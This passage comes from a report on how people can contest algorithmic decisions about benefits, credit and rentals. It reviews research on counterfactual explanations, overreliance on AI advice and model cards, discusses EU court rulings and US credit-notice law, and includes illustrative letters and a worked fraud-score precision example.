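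However, she would need the right counterfactual. The employer could truthfully tell her that she would have had an interview if she had held a PhD. Asking about one characteristic at a time might also miss the problem, because a model could still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. Checking every combination of five yes-or-no characteristics would take 31 questions.

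Even with the right counterfactual, a person may need more evidence to contest a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who did badly on personality tests for low-skilled service jobs. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would still have had to show that his illness had affected the result and that it had little to do with how well he could do the work.

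Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find wrong information. In another of the paper's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts compared with her income. She would notice the error if the bank told her that it would have approved the mortgage with a debt-to-income ratio below 40 per cent and she knew that hers was 30. But the bank could instead tell her that she needed a bigger deposit, which wouldn't reveal the error. It would be much simpler to show Aisha her file and ask whether it was correct.

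Huang and Grote therefore propose letting affected people put their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the law, the statistics and the field. The number of questions would have to be limited, because unlimited questions might let someone copy the model or work out private information about other people. The caseworker would also have to be on the applicant's side, unlike the one who ended Linda Marsh's benefit. This proposal is close to what-if access, so the two papers recommend much the same thing, although they disagree about how much explanations can achieve.

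### When the other side chooses the explanation

A bank that refuses a loan usually decides which explanation the applicant receives, and it can have many to choose from. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant in the German credit data, using a common type of model.

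Choosing a different explanation method has a similar effect. The researchers used four standard methods to explain one person's result from a model that predicted income. SHAP, which divides responsibility for a prediction among the inputs, gave a lot of weight to the first of the 12 inputs. DiCE, which is based on counterfactuals, put the most weight on the ninth. There is no agreed way to decide which is right, because a complicated model usually has no single true reason for its output.

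The bank could also change the explanation, without lying, by switching to another model that is equally accurate. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their explanations for the same person could be quite different even when they made the same prediction. In a test with one typical credit applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

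A convincing explanation is not a sign of a good model. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on real breast-cancer data, reaching 96 per cent accuracy, then trained it again on the same data with randomly assigned labels. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart.

They conclude that explanations produced in this way are useless or even harmful in a dispute. An outside examiner can check whether an explanation matches the system only if she can run test cases on it, and then she may as well ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. Their experiments show how much room a bank has to choose, but not that any bank has abused it. They expect much of their criticism not to apply to models simple enough for people to read, though they knew of no research on how well such models work in disputes.

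Freiesleben and colleagues mention this work briefly and leave the problem open. Their own account assumes that both sides want correct decisions, which is plausible for a bank looking for good borrowers but less so for an organisation that fears having to reopen thousands of old cases.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest that organisations should have to give the explanation that best helps a person understand why a decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this explanation could still leave out race whenever race affected the decision but wasn't the main reason. If applicants choose the questions themselves, the organisation can no longer pick the answers that suit it, but the applicants are then more or less testing the system directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

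### Apartment prices and missed mistakes

The arguments so far concern what a careful reader could conclude from an explanation. Several experiments published between 2018 and 2023 tested what people do with one. Most used simpler models than today's, but their results depend as much on human habits as on the technology.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 laypeople for four experiments. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. On the key test, everyone saw the same prediction, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers had presented the model.

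Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the researchers invented one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who couldn't, even though the excessive value it gave each bathroom was on the screen. The same thing happened in the second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices a tenth as high.

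In the third experiment, about 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, it returned among those who weren't warned about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who were warned, seeing the formula made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the formula gave people so much to read that they paid less attention to the apartment.

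Seeing a short formula with only two inputs did help people with one task, predicting the model's output. It seems people can understand how a model works and still miss its mistakes.

Linda Marsh's council could try both remedies. Its caseworkers could look at a claimant's payslips before seeing the fraud score, and the system could warn them when the claimant is paid every four weeks. But a warning only helps if someone has anticipated the problem. The researchers knew which apartments to mark because they had chosen them to fool the model.

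### When reasons make bad advice more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from models about as accurate as the people themselves. Participants decided whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law-school entrance test. Each condition had about 100 people. Some worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words, and for the law questions it was a short written argument.

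On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. They were right 89 per cent of the time when given a recommendation and a confidence score, and 88 per cent when also given an explanation of the recommended answer. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the other tasks either.

These averages combined two opposite effects. An explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. In this report's terms, the explanations reassured people, because people objected less to the model's advice whether it was good or bad. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the model was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were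 obvious to people.

Bansal and colleagues also gave people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the model was unsure. People became less willing to accept doubtful advice, but their final answers were no more accurate overall. Doubting a recommendation doesn't tell a person the right answer, which is less of a problem for a claimant who already knows her own income than for a caseworker who has to work it out.

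Of these conditions, the written arguments are probably the closest to an explanation from a modern chatbot. No automated method could write good ones at the time, so the researchers adapted explanations of the correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at a similar length. Language models can now write such arguments for almost any answer in seconds. The experiment therefore gives people reason to be wary of fluent justifications, although a test with 20 questions can't show how they would treat a chatbot's account of a benefits decision.

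### Explanations that are cheap to check

Explanations can also help people reject bad advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was wrong a fifth of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze.

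In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium-sized mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving a maze of that size, but hardly less than solving a small one.

The later studies supported the same conclusion. Explanations reduced errors more when they were easier to check, and a coloured line was easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking AI advice against the likely benefit, rather than trusting it blindly.

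*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) sorts 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In five of them it did, for example by showing the passage that answered a trivia question. In all five, people and AI together did better than either did alone. The other 24 explanations didn't allow this check. People with AI advice beat both people alone and AI alone in only three of those cases, and in all three they also did so without the explanation.

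This striking pattern is not an independent test of the theory, because Fok and Weld were trying to explain results that were already known. They acknowledge that explanations allow checking to different degrees, so someone who classified them without knowing the results might have sorted some of them differently.

The maze study also made mistakes unusually easy to see, because whenever the AI was wrong, the researchers made its route pass through a wall. The explanation for a wrong decision about a loan or a benefit may contain no such visible flaw. Fok and Weld also point out that even in a maze, a bad route doesn't prove that no good one exists. Similarly, an organisation might give a poor reason for a correct decision.

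Most of these participants were also paid a few dollars to judge reviews, apartments or mazes that meant nothing to them, which makes them more like a busy caseworker than like Linda Marsh, a tenant who could lose her home. She has a strong reason to check the council's income figure, and could compare it with her payslips in a minute or two. The caseworker would have to find the payslips first, and do the same for every other claim the system had flagged.

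## What must a person be told about a decision in order to appeal it?

Linda Marsh can compare the council's income figure with her payslips only if the council tells her the figure. Researchers have asked people in similar positions what they would want to know. Most people want to know what they are accused of and what the evidence is. European and American law entitle people to some of the information they want. Organisations often fail to provide the accusation and the evidence, even though this is much less than a full account of the system.

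### What people ask for

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people with little or no experience of AI question a researcher about a system for half an hour and then vote on whether to adopt it. Half considered an algorithm for predicting Austrian job-seekers' chances of finding work. A private company built it for the public employment agency, but it never went into use. The others considered a wristband that detects falls by elderly people and tracks how they move, sleep and eat. The participants included job-seekers, job counsellors, pensioners and care workers.

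Participants asked 187 questions about the technical system, 89 about how people would use it, 69 about its background and purpose, and 43 about data. Many of the technical questions came up only after the researchers handed out a list of sample questions, originally collected from AI developers and designers, so the first number overstates how much participants cared about the technology. Unprompted, they were more interested in the system's purpose and how it would work in practice. They asked what society would gain from the job algorithm, whether counsellors would still talk to job-seekers, and how anyone could correct a mistake. One job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal.

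The answers made nine participants more confident in their vote, but only a few thought they understood the system better, and six thought they understood it less. Those six may still have learned something, since people who find out more about a system also find out how much they don't know. The rise in confidence is more worrying for anyone who writes notices, because a reader can become surer of a judgment without being better able to defend it.

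Whether an institution should adopt a system is more a question for a councillor than for a claimant. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to Linda Marsh's in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read a fictional letter in which their own city warned them that they had rented out their home illegally and could face a penalty of up to €21,750. The letter gave them six weeks to object by phone. In the last paragraph, the city mentioned that it used AI to find such cases and gave a case number for looking up more information online.

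Every participant first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. Without a reason, they couldn't tell whether they had broken a rule, the city had overlooked their licence, or it had the wrong home.

The researchers then gave them an information sheet that included a typical technical explanation, which listed facts that had raised the risk score and gave a weight for each. The street code had a weight of 3.87, and whether the person reporting the home was anonymous had 2.5. The list didn't satisfy them, and one said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

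Participants wanted a justification, meaning the rule they had supposedly broken and the evidence that they had broken it. A weight for a street code provides neither, because it helps explain why the city looked at a home but doesn't show that anybody rented it to tourists. Similarly, Linda Marsh's fraud score is the reason a caseworker looked at her claim, but it proves nothing about her income.

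Interest in the system itself depended on what people could do with the information. Those who knew least about AI mostly didn't care how it worked, because they couldn't see how to use that information in an objection. Those who knew more asked about the data because of concerns about privacy and bias. Only people who had worked on fairness in AI wanted details of how developers had built the model. Some participants began to question the system only when they imagined that it had wrongly flagged them for renting out a home. They would have no licence to show, and would find it hard to prove that they hadn't rented the home out.

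Participants also generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted help from an independent third party who understood both the law and the technology and knew about similar cases. They saw challenging the system itself as something to do as a group. One participant would not have tried to discredit the AI unless someone else they knew had also received the letter.

Some of those who read the information sheet thought of new objections. But all the participants had university degrees, and a few said they would not have read the sheet outside an interview. Ordinary claimants would probably read less and spot fewer problems.

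### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions, as one might for state benefits, must provide suitable safeguards of its own.

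Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets anyone ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if it does, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Organisations must also provide this information without being asked, for example when they collect a person's data, but at that stage they haven't yet made a decision to explain.

The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid both rights by having an employee approve whatever the software suggested. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness.

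In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused the claimant a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which facts it had used and how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

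If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, nobody had to explain the score to the loan applicant. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The German court that referred the case to the CJEU was worried about this gap.

The CJEU ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the judges noted a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

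Britain has left the EU, so the ruling doesn't bind Linda Marsh's council. A benefit claimant in an EU country could try the same argument, but she would have to show that caseworkers nearly always followed the system's flags, and the authority holds the figures that would prove it. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids part of this problem because it also covers some decisions that people make with a system's help.

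### A refused phone contract

A later Austrian case dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too weak. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its reasoning. Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", yet the score it sent her indicated that her credit was very good.

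An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, but the Vienna authorities responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had complied. CK went back to court, and the court asked an expert what information she would need. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

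The CJEU set a different test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that the main purpose of the information is to enable a person to give her view of the decision and contest it, so she has to understand the reasons before she objects. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, briefly and in language she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard.

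The words "actually applied" matter in CK's case because the explanation she received was inconsistent with the refusal. If the phone company had relied on a different credit profile, she was entitled to see it and to have Dun & Bradstreet explain how it had arrived at that profile.

The judges suggested it might be enough to give a person a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the outcome. CK could not use such an explanation about her address to find an error in her date of birth. But the judges also noted that Article 15 separately entitles people to see their personal data and check that it is correct. An explanation and a copy of the file are much more useful together than alone. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the kinds of evidence that can reverse a decision.

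Even if CK couldn't read the formula herself, it could still have helped her, because her expert could have read it, as the lawyers did in Idaho. The CJEU ruled that a formula alone is not a sufficient explanation, without ruling that companies may always withhold it.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU rejected that rule because the interests must be weighed case by case. This is an improvement for claimants, although CK might get a summary while only a judge sees the formula. She would then have to rely on the judge to notice anything wrong with it.

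Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the CJEU's answer on what the company had to tell her. The Austrian court still had to settle the dispute itself, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025).

Article 22 may also change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, reports that the European Commission has proposed amending it so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states left that change out. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. The member states still have to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance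 on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article remains in force for now.

### American credit notices

In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan applicant must tell her so in an adverse-action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the specific reasons, and saying that she failed to reach the lender's qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose any credit score it used, name the agency that supplied the report, and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

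The applicant therefore learns about the report without asking. The notice also directs her to the data, where an error is easiest to find. But the lender doesn't have to give the figures behind a reason such as "too much debt for your income", and the income it used may not be in the credit report.

The American rules also differ from the European ones on who is accountable for the score. The lender has to tell the applicant that the credit agency did not make the decision and can't give her the reasons for it. SCHUFA gave much the same answer in Germany, but the CJEU rejected it. An American applicant can make the agency investigate an entry she disputes, but these two laws don't give her a general right to have the lender reconsider the refusal.

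### From notice to appeal

People who receive a good notice may still not appeal. Participants told Yurrita and colleagues they would weigh the cost of legal advice against the size of the penalty. Some participants in Schmude and colleagues' study said they probably wouldn't care about a system even if an institution used it on them, because it didn't interest them or they thought their views wouldn't count.

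Personal help may matter as much as better wording. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of public services, recommends asking applicants whether they want an intermediary to contact them, since a phone number at the bottom of a letter leaves it to them to call. It also suggests that explanations should identify the information an applicant needs to put in context for an appeal. For Linda Marsh, that would be the dates of her paydays.

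Appeal statistics are an obvious but easily misread measure of the gap between being told about a decision and objecting to it. Suppose a council ends 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 40 of them win. The council has lost 80 per cent of appeals, but this doesn't show that most of its decisions were wrong. People with strong evidence or a good adviser are more likely to appeal, so their cases may not be typical. Judging from the appeals alone, the council's error rate could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if none of the 950 people who didn't appeal had a good case, to 99 per cent, if all of them did.

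Idaho's disability budgets illustrate the difficulty. Staff raised most of the budgets they reconsidered, yet officials estimated that the tool gave only a small minority of participants too little. Both could be true if staff mostly reconsidered budgets that looked wrong. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the original decision was mistaken, because the claimant may have supplied a document that the first official didn't have.

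A low appeal rate may mean that most people accept the decision, or that they didn't understand it, couldn't face the paperwork or didn't know they could appeal. To find out how many people with a good case didn't appeal, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of the unappealed decisions.

### Two letters to Linda Marsh

The council could tell Linda Marsh very little, as in this invented letter:

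> We have ended your housing benefit because we could not confirm your income. We are sorry for any difficulty this causes.

Or it could send her the figures:

> We have ended your housing benefit because we could not confirm your income. You told us that you earn £900 every four weeks. Our records show £1,800 for October: £900 on 2 October and £900 on 30 October. A computer system gives every claim a score from 0 to 100 for possible fraud, and a caseworker checks any claim that scores above 70. Yours scored 82, mainly because of the October figure. If anything here is wrong or incomplete, you have until 9 December to call Priya Shah on the number below. She did not work on your claim, and she can restore your benefit. She can also send you a copy of your file.

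From the first letter, Linda Marsh knows that the problem is her income, but not which month or amount. She could send in all her payslips and hope that someone finds the problem. She can't question the score because she doesn't know that the council scored her claim. The council also hasn't told her who could change the decision.

The second letter is much longer, but the part that matters takes only a few seconds to check. The two dates are especially useful because both payments are genuine, so if the council had only asked her whether its data was correct, she would have had to say yes. The council mistakenly treated two four-weekly wages as one month's normal income, an error that anyone paid every four weeks would probably recognise.

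The score and the threshold are less helpful to Linda Marsh. She can see that she was 12 points over the threshold, but not whether she would fall below it if the system spread her wages evenly over the year. The council would have to rerun her claim to find that out. An adviser might learn more from the numbers, particularly after seeing letters from several tenants who all scored above 70 in a month with two paydays. Still, she does learn from the mention of a score that there is a system to complain about.

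Priya Shah's phone number would help even someone who couldn't follow the rest of the letter, because she had no part in the original decision and has the power to reverse it. The letter could also offer a call from a welfare adviser.

Nobody has tested these letters, but there is some reason to expect the second to help people with good cases more than people with bad ones. A tenant who had hidden a second job would recognise the extra wage and see that the council had found it. Linda Marsh would see her own wage counted as if she had received a raise.

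The second letter still doesn't list what the council accepts as proof of income, so she might send payslips when Priya Shah needs bank statements. It also contains no promise to correct the system, so she could win her appeal and get the same letter the next time two of her paydays fall in one month.

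## What can a lay reader do with a model card?

The second letter gives Linda Marsh her score for possible fraud, 82, but not how often a score like that is wrong. A model card is the usual place for that information. It might help her, or a councillor who takes up her case, to argue that the council relies too heavily on the score, though it can't show whether the system misread her wages. Most published cards would be of little use for that argument, because developers often leave out the relevant facts and even people who work with data can misunderstand what remains.

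### The original proposal

Mitchell and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, wanted to expose failures like those found in commercial face-recognition systems before they hurt anyone. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that such systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that they made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. These problems emerged only after the systems were in use, because developers gave buyers very little information about how well their models performed.

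The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The intended use section may be the most valuable to someone who wants to object. It lists uses the developer advises against, an idea partly taken from warning labels on food and toys. If the supplier of the council's system wrote that the score was only for choosing which claims to review, and the council stopped payments because of it, Linda Marsh could point out the conflict without knowing any statistics.

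A model card's "factors" are the groups and conditions for which a model might perform differently, and its quantitative analyses give results for each group and for combinations of groups. Checking one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges disagreed because the company employed many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factory jobs.

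A card can also include the decision threshold and an address for questions and comments. The address is the closest thing on the card to a forum, but the developer doesn't have to answer.

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader for model cards. Most of them build, choose or use models, and affected people came last. The proposal also let developers keep their training methods secret and omit details of the training data that they were unable to provide. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that one reason developers might publish a card was to help potential users pick the right model. A supplier with that motive will write for the council that buys its system rather than for the tenants the system scores.

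### What published cards contain

Most studies of real cards use Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half of the models had a card, though those that did accounted for about 90 per cent of downloads. About three-quarters of the cards had a section on training, but only 15 per cent had one on evaluation. Developers who reported results tended to give a single figure for the whole test, which can hide the kind of failure that Buolamwini found.

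Later counts cover different sets of cards. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four people checked the cards of 500 models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Mehraj, Cao and colleagues (2025) read 90 popular cards from four websites for *AI Model Cards*. *Learning From the Best* (2026) includes a keyword search of 18 popular cards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) uses software to extract information about 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads.

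| Count | Cards or models | Share with something on limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, all cards | 32,111 | 17% |
| Liang and colleagues, most downloaded | 100 | 39% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 | 4% |
| Mehraj and colleagues | 90 | 42% |
| *Learning From the Best* (also counts intended use, risks and misuse) | 18 | 67% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 | 17% |

Popular models generally have better cards, which explains much of the spread. The 4 per cent figure overstates the problem, because the 100 most popular of these text-judging models received nearly all the downloads and few people use the rest. The newest large count may also give too low a figure for limitations, because its software evidently missed some of what developers had written. It found a statement of intended use for none of the 97,940 models, while Mehraj and colleagues found one in 69 of the 90 cards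 they read in full.

A section of a model card can also contain very little information. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needed. Developers often mentioned safety, bias and limitations, but rarely in any depth. Among the 100 most downloaded models that Liang and colleagues examined, nearly nine in ten limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not intended for production. A disclaimer mainly protects the developer, though it could help someone challenge a council that had ignored it.

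Some omissions would leave any reader unable to tell what a model's answers mean. This was the case for 23 per cent of the models that Kadasi and colleagues checked. A model might return "Label 0" or "Label 1", for example, with no indication of which was positive.

The completeness of a model card is a poor guide to the model's performance. Kadasi and colleagues ran the models themselves and found that the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.23, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between a card's completeness and the model's download ranking was 0.62. They also report that 88 per cent of developers overstated their models' performance, but this claim is weaker than it sounds because most developers had not identified their test data, so the researchers used similar data instead. A lower score on different data may only mean that the model doesn't work equally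 well on all data.

Liang and colleagues also wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, and compared these models with similar ones they left alone. Weekly downloads rose moderately for the models with new cards. They measured only downloads, so the experiment can't show whether anyone read a card and decided against a model.

All these studies concern models that developers chose to share. A company that sells fraud scoring to councils has no need to put its model on Hugging Face, so Linda Marsh may have no card to read.

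### Analysts who misread a card

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) asked 20 analysts to think aloud as they explored the published documentation for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four of them thought it sorted text in some way but could not predict what its answers would be, and one mistook the dataset for the model. Three of those who explained it correctly were unsure. Part of the difficulty was that the information was split between two cards, one for a general language model and one for the version developers had adapted to this task.

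Crisan and colleagues call these analysts non-experts, but half of them used programming tools daily or weekly. Their job titles included data scientist and machine learning developer. The researchers turned away 89 volunteers who had never used a machine-learning model, so nobody in Linda Marsh's position took part. She would probably find the card even harder to understand.

The researchers had built an alternative with a plain summary, definitions and warnings about results based on very few examples. Readers could compare the model's performance for different groups and type in their own sentences. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found this interactive card easier to read and understand. The comparison was not quite fair, because everyone saw the standard card first and the researchers then demonstrated the new one themselves. Still, much of the improvement came from better wording and layout,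 which would work just as well on paper.

The eight participants in Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022), who included a lawyer, an executive assistant and two engineers, were less enthusiastic about an interactive card by one of Crisan's co-authors. Most found it overwhelming but considered an ordinary card concise and readable. Several thought the interactive version might suit more advanced readers. Both studies had so few participants that it is hard to say which group is right.

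Three of the analysts who spoke to Crisan and colleagues stressed that they wanted to contest the model's results. The interactive card let them disagree with the model's label for a sentence they had typed, and then updated the performance chart. This helps users find errors, and a similar tool might let Linda Marsh enter two paydays in one month and see the fraud score jump. But clicking "disagree" is not the same as making an objection to somebody who can change the result.

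The sections on ethics and misuse were of little use to these readers. One analyst asked how anyone was supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another understood "bias" as a statistical fault in a model and did not connect it with discrimination. Only four of the 20 said that the examples about sensitive topics could stimulate discussion.

### What campaigners and lawyers found missing

People who investigate AI systems professionally are better placed to use a card. *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, 2024) reports interviews with 13 people from civil-society organisations and six legal experts, nearly all of them in the United States. Each chose one kind of document from Google's Model Cards and Data Cards, Microsoft's Transparency Notes and Datasheets for Datasets, and Meta's System Cards, then commented on a completed example.

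The interviewees' main complaint was that companies had written about the wrong things. Google's card for a face-detection model gave accuracy figures, but one researcher said that many community groups feared the surveillance itself: "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." An attorney objected that such a card separates a model from its uses, where the harm occurs. Kawakami and colleagues describe this as a barrier to protecting the public, because companies treat the people their systems affect as a secondary audience.

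Participants also suspected companies of showing only their best work. Meta's card for the Instagram feed included a few of the rules that determine which posts people see, and one researcher assumed the company had picked the harmless ones. Companies have a legal reason to be selective, since admitting that they know about a possible harm could make them liable. As a result, the models that most need outside criticism may be the ones without a public card.

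Even a frank document might change nothing. An attorney who read Microsoft's Transparency Note for a sentiment-detection tool thought the listed limitations were so serious that disclosing them was not enough, because the company was still selling the product. Kawakami and colleagues call this over-reliance on transparency. Participants also worried that companies were using such documents to shift responsibility onto others. One felt that the opening of a Transparency Note amounted to telling customers that they were responsible for making smart choices.

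That last practice could hurt or help Linda Marsh. If her council's supplier warned customers to check a claimant's income before acting on a flag, the supplier could blame the council for any mistake. But she could use the warning as evidence that the council had ignored the supplier's instructions.

Participants wanted to know who had defined the problem a model was meant to solve, what the developers thought they were fixing, and which technical choices were really policy choices. A campaigner could argue about any of these without knowing how the model works.

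Kawakami and colleagues reported what participants believed about these documents but did not test whether the documents helped anyone bring a challenge. The study took place at Microsoft, and some people declined to take part because they objected to research funded by the technology industry. Other campaigners may be even more critical than those who took part.

### Plainer cards

Brooks, Huang and Mace (2024), in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, propose a separate card for policymakers and rewrite part of Meta's Llama 3.1 card as an example. Where Meta refers to an "auto-regressive language model", they explain that the model learns how pieces of text relate to one another and uses this to predict the next words. This is much easier to follow, but it still gives a councillor no reason to support or oppose the model.

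Another of their examples is more useful. In 2023 a study found child sexual abuse material in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images with captions. A popular model trained on LAION data had a card that warned of disturbing content and described a filter that "strongly reduces the chance" of encountering it. Brooks and colleagues point out that in a check of 3,000 items, the filter had correctly tagged only four of the 12 harmful ones. The number of harmful items is small, but anyone can see that missing eight of 12 is a poor result. The card's warning was already in plain English, but readers lacked this figure.

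Non-experts often don't notice when a test report leaves something out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a system that turns these gaps into plain sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Regulators and non-technical readers see this summary by default, and specialists can switch to a more detailed view. People who tried the system liked having everything in one place, and one was impressed by how much time it saved.

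Other recent studies also provide little evidence about how ordinary readers use model cards. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports a test of redesigned cards on 23 developers and academics who already had experience with language models. In medicine, *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to patients' views of AI documentation. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that people who better understood charts of biased models trusted those models less, an encouraging result, though the charts were not model cards.

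Researchers have asked whether readers understand a model card, like it or would use it at work, but none of these studies tests whether readers can use a card to contest a model. They don't appear to have given people cards for both faulty and sound models and recorded which models those people objected to.

### A fraud score with 95 per cent accuracy

Suppose the supplier of the council's system does publish a card, and it gives the system's accuracy as 95 per cent. The figure comes from a test on 100,000 past claims, 2,000 of which were wrong. The system flagged 5,000 claims, including 1,000 of the wrong ones.

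| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 4,000 | 94,000 | 98,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all claims that the system sorted correctly. The system rightly flagged 1,000 claims and rightly left 94,000 alone, so its accuracy is 95,000 out of 100,000, or 95 per cent. A system that never flagged anything would be useless, but it would score 98 per cent by being right about the 98,000 correct claims. Because wrong claims are so rare, a reader can learn very little about the flags from the accuracy figure.

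Linda Marsh needs to know what share of flagged claims were wrong. Statisticians call this precision, and here it is 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20 per cent. Four in five people the system flagged had done nothing wrong. She can tell the council this without using technical terms, and ask why a caseworker treated the flag as a reason to doubt her.

The council can reasonably reply that only 2 per cent of all claims are wrong, so a flagged claim is ten times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random. That justifies checking her payslips, but not ending her benefit.

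The same 4,000 people account for about 4 per cent of the 98,000 correct claims, so the supplier could truthfully make the system look much better by writing that it leaves 96 per cent of honest claimants alone. A reader who saw only the 96 per cent figure might conclude that a flag was almost certainly right.

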